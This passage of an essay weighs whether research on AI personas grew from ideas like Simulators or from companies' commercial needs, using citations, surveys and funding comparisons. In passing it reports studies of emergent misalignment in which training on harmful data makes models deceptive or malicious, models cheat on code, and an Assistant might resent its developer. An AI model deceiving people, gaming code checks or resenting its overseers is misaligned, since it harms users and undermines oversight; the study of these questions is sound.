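If *Simulators* and similar texts changed what people worked on, later papers should cite them. Marks and colleagues do, claiming no originality and listing six earlier works, published between 2022 and 2025, that discussed the same ideas. But they cite these works to give credit, which doesn't show that reading them led anyone to start a project.

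OpenAI's paper on persona features has the opposite problem. It cites none of the six works, but it interprets the toxic persona feature as "a simulated character with consistent traits", which closely resembles janus's language. It does cite other research on personas, including a study that explained truthful and false answers by the kind of character a model imitates. The researchers also thank Evan Hubinger, lead author of one of the six works, for feedback, along with Jack Lindsey and Sam Marks, who later wrote *The Persona Selection Model*. The OpenAI team may have picked up the framing in conversation or arrived at it independently. A citation count would show no influence in either case.

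A paper can also cite work from both framings. Jagadeesh and colleagues based their hypothesis that good behavior depends on broad traits partly on emergent misalignment and the persona selection model. But they chose the traits partly to address older worries, citing Omohundro on the tendency to seek power as a means to other ends. An analyst who counts citations would put this paper under both framings.

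A more informative test is to ask what the study would lose if its authors had never read the cited work. Without the research on personas, Jagadeesh and colleagues would have had less reason to expect that training on health conversations would reduce cheating on code, as it did. They would still have had several other sources for the worry about power if they had not read Omohundro. By this test, the persona framing influenced the experiment more, although the older framing also affected which traits they included.

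For a large set of papers, an analyst can estimate how much of the citing is courtesy with the same algebra that corrects for misclassification:

share influenced = (share citing − courtesy rate) / (citation rate among the influenced − courtesy rate)

The courtesy rate is the fraction of uninfluenced authors who cite a framing text anyway. Suppose 40% of persona papers cite the text, and 60% of influenced authors do. The text then influenced half of the papers if the courtesy rate is 20%, but only a fifth if it is 35%. To estimate the courtesy rate and the citation rate among influenced authors, the analyst would have to ask a sample of authors which works changed their plans, so the estimates would have the weaknesses of interviews.

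### Comparing companies with universities and nonprofits

Universities don't have chatbots to make more appealing, so product needs can't easily explain their persona research. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the University of Bonn tested the persona account on four models with public weights. Training on harmful data strengthened features for deception, sarcasm and the characters that people have models play to get around safeguards, and weakened features for the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening a single feature caused up to 62% of a well-behaved model's answers to become misaligned. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

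These findings are of some use to a company, but the Bonn group had no product to protect, so its work is good evidence that the persona account interests people for its own sake. It is weaker evidence that the interest arose independently of companies, because the group tested an account OpenAI had published the year before. If OpenAI had a commercial reason for its study, that reason influenced the Bonn research even though no one there shared it.

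When academics follow up companies' papers, the comparison makes commercial motives look less important than they are. In the earlier invented example, the persona share rose by 15 points at companies and 8 at universities, so product needs appeared to add 7 points. If 5 of the universities' 8 points came from following up the companies' papers, the share would have risen by only 3 points without product needs, and product needs would have added 12.

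Nonprofits have other ties to companies. Truthful AI in effect needed OpenAI's permission to train GPT-4o on insecure code. Anthropic and OpenAI are partners in The Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. An analyst should record who supplied the model, the computing power and the money for each project, then repeat the comparison with only the groups that received none of these from an AI company. There may be few such groups, and few of their researchers will study the most capable models, so a difference between them and the companies could come from access to models rather than motive.

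### Interviews and surveys

Asking researchers why they changed direction works fairly well for establishing facts about how a project began. Betley's account of the insecure-code experiment is credible partly because it attributes much of the discovery to luck, while someone inventing a flattering account would probably have claimed to foresee the result. The account is also supported by a separate paper, published a month before, that reported the earlier experiment on risky choices.

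Questions about motive are harder to answer because few safety researchers would like to tell an interviewer, or themselves, that they study personas to sell subscriptions. Critics who have left a company may have an incentive to allege commercial motives. Stated reasons also become more definite as other people repeat them. For example, Anthropic wrote only that character training might partly explain why people found Claude 3 engaging. *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification*, an online post by outside researchers, states that Anthropic cited character training as the reason people like talking to Claude 3.

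The same work can seem more or less commercial depending on the audience it is explained to. In May 2025, Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character, explained it to reporters at Anthropic's first developer event. Kantrowitz (2025) reports that the company wants Claude to behave like a "well-liked traveler". This description alone would make the work sound like product design, but Claude's constitution presents much the same work as a matter of values.

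Anthropic wrote its share-sale filing for investors, so it had a legal reason to disclose risks and a commercial reason to sound normal. This may be why the filing, as Mowshowitz reads it, mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Its wording is therefore weak evidence of why Anthropic's researchers study personas.

Interviewers can reduce these problems by asking about particular decisions. "Which project did you put aside to start this one, and who had to approve it?" is better than "Why do you study personas?", because the interviewer can check the answer with colleagues and against documents. Interviewing managers and researchers separately also helps, since a manager may approve a project for a different reason than the researcher had for proposing it.

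A survey can use a list experiment to estimate how many respondents had a commercial motive without asking anyone to admit to it. Half of the respondents see four possible reasons for their choice of topic and report only how many apply to them. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, "it would help a product". If the first group reports 2.1 reasons on average and the second reports 2.5, about 40% of respondents had the commercial reason.

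With 50 people in each group and a typical spread of about one reason, the survey's margin of error is 39 percentage points, so if the estimate is 40%, the true figure could be anywhere from 1% to 79%. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take roughly 770 people in each group, more than the whole technical safety field had in 2025 by McAleese's estimate. A direct anonymous question would give a more precise estimate, but people would answer it less honestly.

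### The case for ideas and the case for commerce

Supporters of the framing account can point out that janus posted *Simulators* about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when no company had a popular chatbot whose personality needed attention. People with nothing to sell then helped develop the idea. Researchers have also pursued questions with little commercial value, such as whether a language model has agency of its own behind the Assistant.

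Some of the resulting advice could cost a company money, and a product team would be unlikely to ask for it. Marks and colleagues suggest that developers might have to give up uses of AI that no plausible persona would endorse. They also recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does, because it might otherwise resent its developer.

A defender of the commercial account can reply that essays take few resources to write. The idea was available in 2022, but large experiments on it became common only after companies had assistants to sell and teams to improve them. On this view, *Simulators* supplied the vocabulary, but the experiments depended on funding that came with chatbots. Recommendations don't require a company to give anything up until it follows them, and a reputation for taking such questions seriously may itself attract customers and staff.

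The case for a commercial motive starts with a chatbot's personality, which its users experience directly. Marks and colleagues accept that assistants seem human partly because developers train them to, and that Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly. Even research on malicious personas protects a product. OpenAI's researchers warn that careless or poisoned training data could make a model misaligned, including through the training services that developers sell. A customer whose customized model starts recommending crimes will probably switch to another provider. A commercial motive also explains why agent foundations gained so little from the boom in safety research, since companies can't use theorems about ideal agents in their next release.

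The commercial explanation is too broad. Almost any safety failure can embarrass a company, so product needs would explain a rise in work on robustness, honesty or monitoring just as well. They don't explain why researchers adopted the idea of a persona in particular. The commercial explanation also predicts studies of what keeps people talking, and some OpenAI job postings do describe such work, but the best-known persona papers are about malice, deception and how training generalizes. For instance, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features can restore good behavior in a misaligned model but do little to make a good model misbehave. A defender of the commercial explanation could reply that companies have good reason to publish research on malice and keep research on engagement private.

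On present evidence, the answer differs from project to project. A surprising result explains the burst of work on emergent misalignment in 2025 better than either motive does. Anthropic's character training probably served both motives from the start, but no public document from before the decision shows whether both were necessary. The persona framing's influence is clearest in 2026, when Marks and colleagues used it to recommend training methods and Jagadeesh and colleagues based an experiment partly on it.

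Anthropic's planned share sale could provide a better test, because it should increase commercial pressure without changing anyone's evidence about what AI is like. If product needs drive persona research, the company's work should move toward users' satisfaction, customization and cost in the years after the sale, while university research keeps its old mix of questions. If ideas drive it, company and university research should change together. The sale will also bring money, new staff and more careful review of publications, any of which could change the public record by itself. Anyone who wants to run the test should code Anthropic's persona projects by research question before trading begins. They should include job postings, which reveal some of the work the company may later decide not to publish.
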